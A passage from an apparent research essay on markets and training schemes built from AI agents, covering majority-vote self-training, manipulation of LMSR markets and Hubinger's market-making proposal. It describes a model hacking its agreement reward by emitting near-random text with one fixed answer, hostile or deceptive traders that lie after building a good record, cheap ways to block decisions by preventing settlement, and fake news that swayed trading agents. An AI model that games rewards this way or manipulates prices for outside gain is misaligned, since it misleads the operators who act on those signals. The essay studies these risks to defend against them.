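The payments also differ. In the forecasting experiment, participants never receive the share's income, so the share's value matters to them only through its effect on the price. In the two trading experiments, agents collect that income and get 14 for each share at the end. An agent that refuses to pay more than 14 cannot expect to lose, whatever the others do. Agents also have limited cash and cannot borrow, so they can push the price only so far. This probably explains why the pricing errors in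 the trading experiments were smaller than the share's value, while forecasters pushed the price to 16 times the value.

Neither point explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well in one trading experiment and much worse in the other. Their typical errors were 0.7 and 0.9 in the markets of Henning and colleagues, and 4.3 and 5.3 in those of Ouyang and Sui. The two designs are nearly the same but differ in length and wording, and nobody has tested which difference matters. A model that prices well in one such market may therefore do badly after a small change in its instructions.

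Leading models are now much stronger than any of these, and a market of their copies would probably find the fundamental value. But Gemini 3 Flash also found it, then abandoned it when the other participants did not use it. Larger simulations can also be unstable. Ren and colleagues describe one with up to 1,000 agents in which optimistic beliefs spread and became self-fulfilling.

### Closing a position before settlement

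If traders can close their positions before settlement, contracts on statements can also attract traders who care only about the price. Suppose a statement has a true probability of 0.30, and a market maker using the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with b = 100 quotes that price. A trader who knows the true probability buys 44 contracts for 15.4, which moves the price to 0.40. The contracts will pay 13.3 on average at settlement, so the trader should expect a loss if they hold them until then.

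But other traders may take the rise as evidence that the statement is true and push the price to 0.60. The first trader can then sell its contracts back for 24.1, a profit of 8.7, whether or not the statement is true. The followers have paid 40.5 for contracts that will pay 24.3 on average.

The followers do lose wealth at settlement, and if no new ones arrive, the market eventually runs out of them. But the first trader is now richer and will have more influence on later prices, although none of its own forecasts has proved right. The log-loss bound for Kelly bettors depends on wealth being a record of accuracy, so it doesn't cover a market where traders can gain wealth this way.

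A ban on selling would not solve the problem. The trader could buy 44 contracts on the opposite outcome for 20.1. The two positions together pay 44.2 at settlement whatever the outcome, so the profit is again 8.7. The operator would have to ban any offsetting of positions, which would also stop honest traders from undoing their bets when they change their minds. Accepting only one report from each member, as the wagering method of Luo and colleagues does, completely removes the motive to bet on the price, but members can't learn from a price either.

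The Hayek machine is the most exposed to bubbles because its sub-agents earn part of their money by resale. A logical inductor can also have bubbles, but they can't last forever. Kelly bettors who settle each question before opening the next have nobody to resell to.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Some training methods reward agreement directly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The method treats the most common answer as correct, without checking it against the real answer, and uses reinforcement learning to make solutions with that answer more likely.

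This reward reinforces a shared error even more strongly than the pricing rule does. Under the pricing rule, a shared forecast of 100 produces a price of 98, which leaves a small loss and slowly pulls the forecast back towards 60. But a wrong answer that all 32 solutions share earns the full reward.

At first the method roughly doubled the accuracy of the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, the model's best result matched what it achieved when trained on real answers. With the third and hardest set, it reached about 75% of that level.

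On that third set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, because the model's answers always agree with each other. Training on an easier set for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

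Other researchers have seen the same thing. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes improved briefly before its accuracy fell to nearly zero. In one example, its reasoning steps were correct, but it gave "0" as its final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports lasting gains only for a model specialized in mathematics. A general model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 updates.

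### When a wrong majority wins

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model prefers a wrong answer, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time, the majority vote is wrong about 75% of the time with 11 samples and 98% of the time with 101.

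Training then strengthens the preference. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. When two answers start out close, chance can decide which one wins. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) simulates a question on which the answer that started out second most likely won 30% of the time, because it happened to win a few early votes. As in a cascade, the first few draws matter far more than later ones.

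They also trained real models on multiple-choice questions and called a question decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the groups of questions they kept training on for 300 updates, the winning answer did not later change for any of the 1,792 decided questions, though on hard questions it was often wrong.

### Why majority training works at all

Majority training does more than strengthen a model's existing preferences; it can teach the model things that its own vote did not contain. In an earlier study by Zuo and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote from 66.4% to 85.2% on a standard mathematics test. After training, even single answers were on average more accurate than the original vote.

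*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by the way each update combines a batch of questions. At the batch sizes studied, a question's own label caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Wrong labels on different questions mostly push the model in unrelated directions, while right labels push it in a shared direction. With four times as many questions, the combined effect of unrelated pushes only doubles, while that of pushes in a shared direction quadruples.

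Suppose somebody reverses each reward independently with probability ε, which is below one half. The expected update is then

(1 − 2ε) × the update with correct rewards

Reversing 30% of the rewards makes the update 60% shorter but leaves its direction unchanged. Reversing the same share by a single rule, such as penalizing the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, ruined the direction. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

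The optimistic and pessimistic findings are compatible because the two teams trained their models differently. Wilson and colleagues used large batches of varied questions, and they expect errors to accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions. Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on small sets of up to 64 questions.

But repetition can't explain every collapse. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per update, so 600 updates cover at most 9,600 of the roughly 17,400 problems in their hardest set. Accuracy therefore began to fall before the model had finished its first pass. The small batches may have contributed. Wilson and colleagues estimate, for a different model, that the shared direction starts to dominate only at about 37 to 50 questions. Once the model has learned to give one fixed answer that earns a reward on every question, the errors all push in the same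 direction and no longer cancel.

### Bringing back an outside check

At first, a narrow majority is a useful warning that the most common answer may be wrong. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), the chance that this answer was right was almost proportional to its number of votes, so a trainer could ignore questions with narrow majorities. But this warning disappears when the model collapses, because nearly all its answers to a question then match and are nearly always wrong.

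Another approach is to intervene before a wrong majority takes over. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such method, TTRL-Guard, which looks for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the votes. TTRL-Guard still has no independent evidence of which answer is correct.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence to the vote by checking solutions with tools and giving verified ones more weight. This matters most on difficult problems, where wrong majorities are much more common. The checks play the same role in training as settlement does in a market, because a wrong answer can lose even if every sample agrees on it.

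A trainer can also get much of the benefit from a small number of known answers. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping some problems with correct solutions out of the training data, testing the model on them regularly, and stopping training when its accuracy peaks. The model can't learn to match these answers because they never enter the reward, but the trainer can use them to detect when agreement and accuracy start to diverge.

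## Manipulation by a trader with a large budget

A manipulator moves the price for a gain outside the market and expects to lose money inside it, unlike someone who inflates a bubble and hopes to sell at a profit. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, mention politicians who bet on themselves to raise the market's estimate of their chances. A software trader can have a similar motive whenever somebody acts on the price. If a company uses a market of agents to judge whether a project is safe, an agent that would get computing time from the project gains when the price of "safe" goes up.

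### What it costs to move a price

Suppose a statement has a true probability of 0.50, and an LMSR market maker with b = 100 quotes that price. As before, moving the price to 0.90 takes about 220 contracts and costs 161. The contracts pay 110 on average, so a manipulator expects to lose 51. A trader who knows the true probability can restore the price by buying 220 contracts on the opposite outcome for about 59. These also pay 110 on average, so this trader expects to gain the 51 that the manipulator expects to lose.

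In general, moving the price from the true probability q to p costs the manipulator, on average,

b [ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ]

| Price after manipulation | Manipulator spends | Manipulator's expected loss | Corrector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.60 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 69 | 14 | 41 |
| 0.90 | 161 | 51 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 391 | 161 | 68 |

In this example, the corrector always needs less cash than the manipulator. But a corrector with 20 can only lower the price from 0.90 to about 0.74.

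A manipulator loses little by distorting a price slightly, and a trader who corrects the distortion earns equally little. This matters when an operator's decision depends on a price threshold. If the true probability is 0.48 and the operator goes ahead whenever the price is above 0.50, a manipulator can push the price to 0.52 for an expected loss of 0.32. A trader who corrects the price can expect to earn only that 0.32, which may not cover the cost of the research.

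### The argument that manipulators help

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that the manipulator's losses can make prices more accurate, because they pay other traders to become informed. They adapt a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which a market maker sees only the total of all orders and can't tell informed trades from noise. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, one trader knows the asset's value. If σ_v is the standard deviation of that value and σ_u that of the noise, the informed trader's expected profit is

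σ_v σ_u / 2

Doubling the noise doubles the informed trader's profit. It doesn't make the price less accurate, because the informed trader increases their orders in proportion. If the extra profit also leads somebody to buy better information, the price becomes more accurate. In the model of Grossman and Stiglitz, whose traders dislike risk, the added noise and the added information cancel out, so accuracy doesn't change.

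Hanson and Oprea treat the manipulator as a new source of noise. Their argument depends on several premises, some of which may not hold in a software market.

Other traders must know that somebody may be manipulating the price. If they also know which way the manipulator pushes the price on average, they can allow for it, so the average target price has no effect in the model. They profit from the part of the manipulation they can't predict.

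The traders who correct the price must also have enough money to take the other side of the manipulator's trades. An earlier draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders don't mind risk, and Kyle's model sets no limit on their budgets. The corrector with a budget of 20 doesn't fit this description.

The extra profit from trading against a manipulator has to lead to extra information. In a public market, people can join or do more research when there is money to be made. A fixed group of models that answer from memory can do neither, so the manipulator's losses would make the honest traders richer without adding any information to the market.

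Finally, the manipulator must care how much the manipulation costs. In the model, its gain outside the market depends on the squared distance between the price and its target, so beyond some point, moving the price further isn't worth the trading loss.

In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson claims that prices are more accurate on average in a market where traders expect manipulators than in one where they don't. He acknowledges that a manipulator who buys raises the price if everyone else's actions are held fixed. An operator choosing a system should care about average accuracy, but it doesn't protect any particular decision.

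### Experiments with manipulators

Early laboratory experiments supported Hanson and Oprea. In a 2006 study by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned a bonus for a high median price. The other traders knew which way these traders were biased and allowed for it, so the manipulation had no effect. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who forecast an asset's value from the market alone. Traders who earned a bonus when observers forecast a particular value tried to move the price, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

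Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, point out that the manipulators in both earlier experiments paid for their own trading losses, and that each had a reason to let the others pay for the manipulation. They removed these restraints by giving manipulators plenty of money and rewarding them only when observers invested in the wrong outcome. The manipulators also knew the asset's true value, while eight ordinary traders each had a signal that was right two thirds of the time. The manipulators could destroy the market's ability to combine these signals, and they misled the observers.

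The experiment deliberately favoured the manipulators, and Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind. But it shows that it matters whether manipulators are rich and indifferent to losses, as these were. Traders' unaccepted offers remained informative, so a careful observer could still have learned something from them. An LMSR market has no such offers, because the market maker publishes a single price.

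The premise that manipulators attract other traders has mixed support. *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2025) found that ordinary traders tried to profit by trading against manipulators who targeted the day's last price. Prices still became less accurate, and the mere possibility of manipulation reduced liquidity, making it harder to trade without moving the price. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on the price and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

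### Five-point shocks in 817 markets

Earlier studies of real markets suggested that manipulation doesn't distort prices for long. In 1998, the economist Colin Camerer published an experiment in which he placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied historical attempts to manipulate election markets and found that prices moved at first but soon returned close to their previous levels.

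Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, then raised the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by five points in another and left the third alone.

| Time after the trades | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Prices recovered more in markets with more traders or more activity, and on questions that also appeared on another forecasting site. A follow-up in markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars gave broadly similar results.

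Rasooly and Rozzi attribute the persistence partly to learning. Traders who see a higher price revise their estimates upwards, so fewer of them think it needs correcting. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that a five-point change was small enough to look plausible. The low reward for correcting small errors probably also played a part, although Manifold uses a different pricing formula from the LMSR.

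This experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, who compare markets where traders expect manipulation with markets where they don't. The traders on Manifold had no particular reason to suspect these trades. But a manipulator in a software market wouldn't reveal itself either, and although the average market in the sample had only 27 traders, most groups of language models are smaller.

### A whale among a hundred traders

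Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest and a fixed, biased belief. Their analysis gives a simple result. If ρ is the whale's share of the money and Δ is the error in its belief, the error in the settled price is

δ = ρΔ

When traders are Kelly bettors, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If a trader with 40% of the money believes a probability is 0.60, and the other traders correctly believe it is 0.50, the price will be 0.54, which is 0.04 too high.

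In the simulations, a whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, which Smart and colleagues describe as considerable resilience. But the whale's belief was wrong by only 0.10, and a manipulator has no reason to stay that close to the truth if it has enough money to bet on a more extreme probability. By the same formula, a whale that bets as though the probability were 0.99 can move the price by 0.04 with about 8% of the money.

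The distortion lasted longer when the other traders were slow to update their beliefs. Moderate copying of the price made little difference, but when traders relied entirely on the price, errors faded more slowly and the price began to oscillate. A whale also raised the typical profit of well-informed traders, as Hanson and Oprea would predict. But the traders couldn't use that profit to buy better information, so the simulation doesn't test the rest of Hanson and Oprea's argument.

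Smart and colleagues were thinking of a French trader who bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket before the 2024 US presidential election. The price of a bet on Trump rose for a time, and some commentators suspected that the trader was trying to make Trump's victory look inevitable. The trader said he only wanted to make money, which he did when Trump won.

If he was telling the truth, he wasn't manipulating the market, however far he moved the price. His profit doesn't prove he was honest, since a manipulator can also turn out to be right. His trades don't prove it either, because a manipulator and an honest trader with a strong opinion would both buy. The simulation can't help because its whale has a biased belief but no motive. An operator of software traders has better evidence, since it can read each trader's instructions and check whether that trader's bets match the beliefs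 it reports elsewhere.

### Wealth earned honestly and spent on one lie

In a market that settles its questions, the richest trader usually has the best record. But some traders get rich by luck, as Qian's all-or-nothing bettors did, or by reselling contracts during a bubble. Several traders can also act as one if they follow the same hidden instruction. Nine copies of a model that each hold a tenth of the market's wealth would then have as much influence as one trader holding nine tenths.

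A good record doesn't guarantee that the next bet is honest. Suppose one trader has 0.9 of the wealth and another has 0.1, and both know that a statement has a 5% chance of being true. If the richer one bets as though the chance were 99%, the price is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.90

If the statement turns out to be false, the liar's share of the wealth falls to about 0.09. This penalty is severe, but the operator may already have acted on the price.

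The log-loss bound doesn't rule this out. From this point on, the market's total loss can exceed the honest trader's by at most ln 10, or about 2.30, and the single lie uses up 2.21 of that. The bound limits how often a trader can afford such a lie, but it doesn't account for how important the question is.

The lying trader can also earn its wealth back by forecasting honestly. Suppose the statements it forecasts are true 80% of the time, while the other trader gives them a 50% probability. It then needs about 24 settled questions to regain 90% of the wealth, after which it can lie again.

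A logical inductor has the same problem, because its traders include programs that bet accurately for a million days and then bet on something false. Its guarantees cover only the long run, so the price on the day of the false bet may be very wrong.

An operator could reduce the danger by looking at the individual bets as well as the price. The liar and the honest trader together produce the same price as two traders who both believe 0.90, but their bets show a sharp disagreement that the operator could investigate before acting.

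### Decisions that prevent settlement

A trader who manipulates a price can lose money only if the statement is settled, and sometimes the decision based on the price prevents that. Suppose the statement is "this software update will cause an outage", and a company cancels any update for which the price exceeds 0.50. A trader who doesn't believe the statement pushes the price to 0.90, and the company cancels the update. Nobody finds out whether it would have caused an outage, so the market returns everyone's stakes. The trader loses nothing and can do the same with the next update.

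In this market, a manipulator can block an update for free but risks losing money by promoting a dangerous one. If the trader pushes the price of a dangerous update down to 0.10, the company installs it, the outage happens and the trader loses its bet.

The company could restore the penalty by installing one in twenty of the rejected updates, chosen at random, and multiplying the stakes by 20 in those cases. On average, lying would then cost as much as if every question settled. But moving the price from 0.50 to 0.90 would put about 3,200 at risk instead of 161, and honest traders would need deposits just as large. The company would also have to install updates that it expected to fail, which may be acceptable if the result is a minor outage but not if it can't be undone.

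### Hostile language models in a market and a debate

Begin and colleagues also tested their market of ten Llama copies with some hostile traders among them. They instructed each hostile copy to work out the right answer and bet against it. For comparison, they ran debates in which the hostile copies argued for the wrong answer.

| Honest copies | Hostile copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
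|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

The market did better than debate when most of the copies were hostile, and worse otherwise. Only the difference with nine hostile copies is clearly larger than the margins of error. Settlement probably explains this difference, because a copy that bet against the truth tended to lose wealth and influence as the questions went on, while a hostile debater could be just as persuasive on the last question as on the first. One honest copy working alone scored 70.2%, so the hostile traders still lowered the market's score considerably.

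In another version, hostile traders skipped a bet whenever the price of the true answer was above 0.65. They skipped about 45% of their bets, and accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight hostile traders and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. Begin and colleagues conclude that the rising cost of moving an LMSR price deters attackers. However, the researchers imposed the skipping rule on the traders, and a manipulator with enough to gain outside the market would keep paying. Begin and colleagues also call the improvement an upper bound, because their overconfident traders placed unusually large bets.

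These hostile traders lied on every question, which is the behaviour that settlement penalises most effectively. The experiment didn't include a trader that answers 49 questions honestly and lies on the fiftieth.

### A model that earns its reward by changing another's estimate

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposes a market in which the trader's only job is to move the price. The setup has two models and a human judge. The first model, the market maker, predicts what the human will believe after hearing all the arguments, and this prediction serves as the price. The second model, the trader, writes an argument meant to change the prediction as much as possible. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The developers then keep the first model to answer questions and discard the second.

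Hubinger arrived at this by imagining a trader who can change the probability of an event. If the price is p and the trader can change the probability to p′, a stake of k returns an expected profit of

k(p′ − p)/p if p′ is higher, or k(p − p′)/(1 − p) if it is lower

A trader who buys at a price of 0.50 and then acts to raise the event's probability to 0.80 makes an expected profit of 60% of the stake. If the price is stable with such traders in the market, it must already account for anything they could do. In the proposal, the event is the human's final opinion and the actions are arguments. A trader gains nothing from a misleading argument if the first model predicts that a later argument will expose it.

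This requires a trader that maximizes only its reward for the current step. Hubinger notes that a trader that plans ahead might release its information slowly to collect more reward. It could also move the estimate back and forth. Suppose the reward is the size of each change. An honest argument that moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.80 earns 0.30. If the trader first uses a misleading argument to lower the estimate to 0.20, then uses the honest one to raise it to 0.80, it earns 0.30 plus 0.60, or 0.90, provided the first model updates on both.

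The method also finds what people will believe, which may not be true, since Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince the human more than true ones. To partly address this, he suggests letting the trader question and inspect earlier versions of itself, so that it can earn a reward by exposing their lies. A commenter objected that the human must reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas in a debate the human only has to judge which of two arguments is better. If each argument can add only two numbers, summing a long list by market making takes about as many arguments as there are numbers, while debaters can find the error in a few steps.

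Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, built a simplified version with 16 models. One copy of a model gave a probability and its reasons, and another wrote a one-sentence argument to shift that probability. The exchange ended after ten estimates, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose between the first and final answers by an average of 6.1 points for Qwen models, 5.0 for Llama models and 2.7 for OpenAI's. On a test about justice, Qwen models gained 10 points, while the other two families lost about 1.

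Some of the gain may come simply from a second look at the question. But a second look doesn't always help. Begin and colleagues found that a Llama model became 9.2 points less accurate on TruthfulQA after three rounds of revising its own answers. An opposing argument may therefore be useful in itself.

The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation. Gho and colleagues prompted the models rather than training them, so the traders had no reward to pursue. They also instructed the traders not to make anything up. Gho and colleagues state that they assumed good faith and that nobody has explored how the method performs with deceptive agents.

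A trader that persuades others doesn't need wealth, so budget limits can't stop it. Ren and colleagues describe a system that wrote fake financial news for trading agents and refined it based on their reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached an agent's decision and 26.7% changed a trade.

### Limits on wealth

The obvious defence against a wealthy manipulator is to limit each trader's wealth. Some older prediction markets limited how much each person could stake. PredictIt, for example, allowed about $3,500 per person in each market, whereas Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could accept trades of up to $100 million from large firms. Smart and colleagues recommend considering limits on trade sizes or budgets in election markets where regulators can enforce them.

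A limit on wealth also stops the market from learning which trader to trust. The table shows both effects for a trader that has reached the limit. When it lies, it reports 0.99 while everyone else reports the true probability of 0.05. When only it is right, it reports the true probability of 0.80 while everyone else reports 0.50. The last column shows how much the market's average log loss per question exceeds an accurate trader's.

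| Largest share allowed | Price when it lies | Price when it alone is right | Extra log loss when it alone is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.054 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.128 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.159 |

With a limit of 20%, the lie does little harm, but the market price reflects little of what the best trader knows. The total extra loss averages about 13 after 100 questions and never stops growing. Without a limit, it could never exceed 6.9, even if the accurate trader had started with only a thousandth of the wealth.

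Limiting each trader's wealth sacrifices less if several traders are accurate, since together they can still hold most of the wealth. But an operator who relies on this must make sure the traders are separate. On a platform with anonymous accounts, a rich trader can evade the limit by opening more accounts. If the traders are programs run by the operator, the operator knows which programs it runs and can apply one limit to all copies of a model combined.

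Ngo suggests diminishing returns, which would be a milder restriction. If influence grew with the square root of wealth, the liar with 0.9 of the wealth would have 0.75 of the influence, and its lie would produce a price of 0.76 instead of 0.90. This helps less than a strict limit, but it still lets an accurate trader gain influence without a ceiling.

An operator could also keep two sets of weights. On ordinary questions, which settle soon and have little effect, the price would weight traders by their full wealth, which could grow or shrink without limit. For a decision that is hard to reverse, the operator would calculate a second price from the same beliefs, capping each trader's weight. If the two prices differed widely, the operator would know that the result depended on one trader and could examine that trader's reasons before acting.
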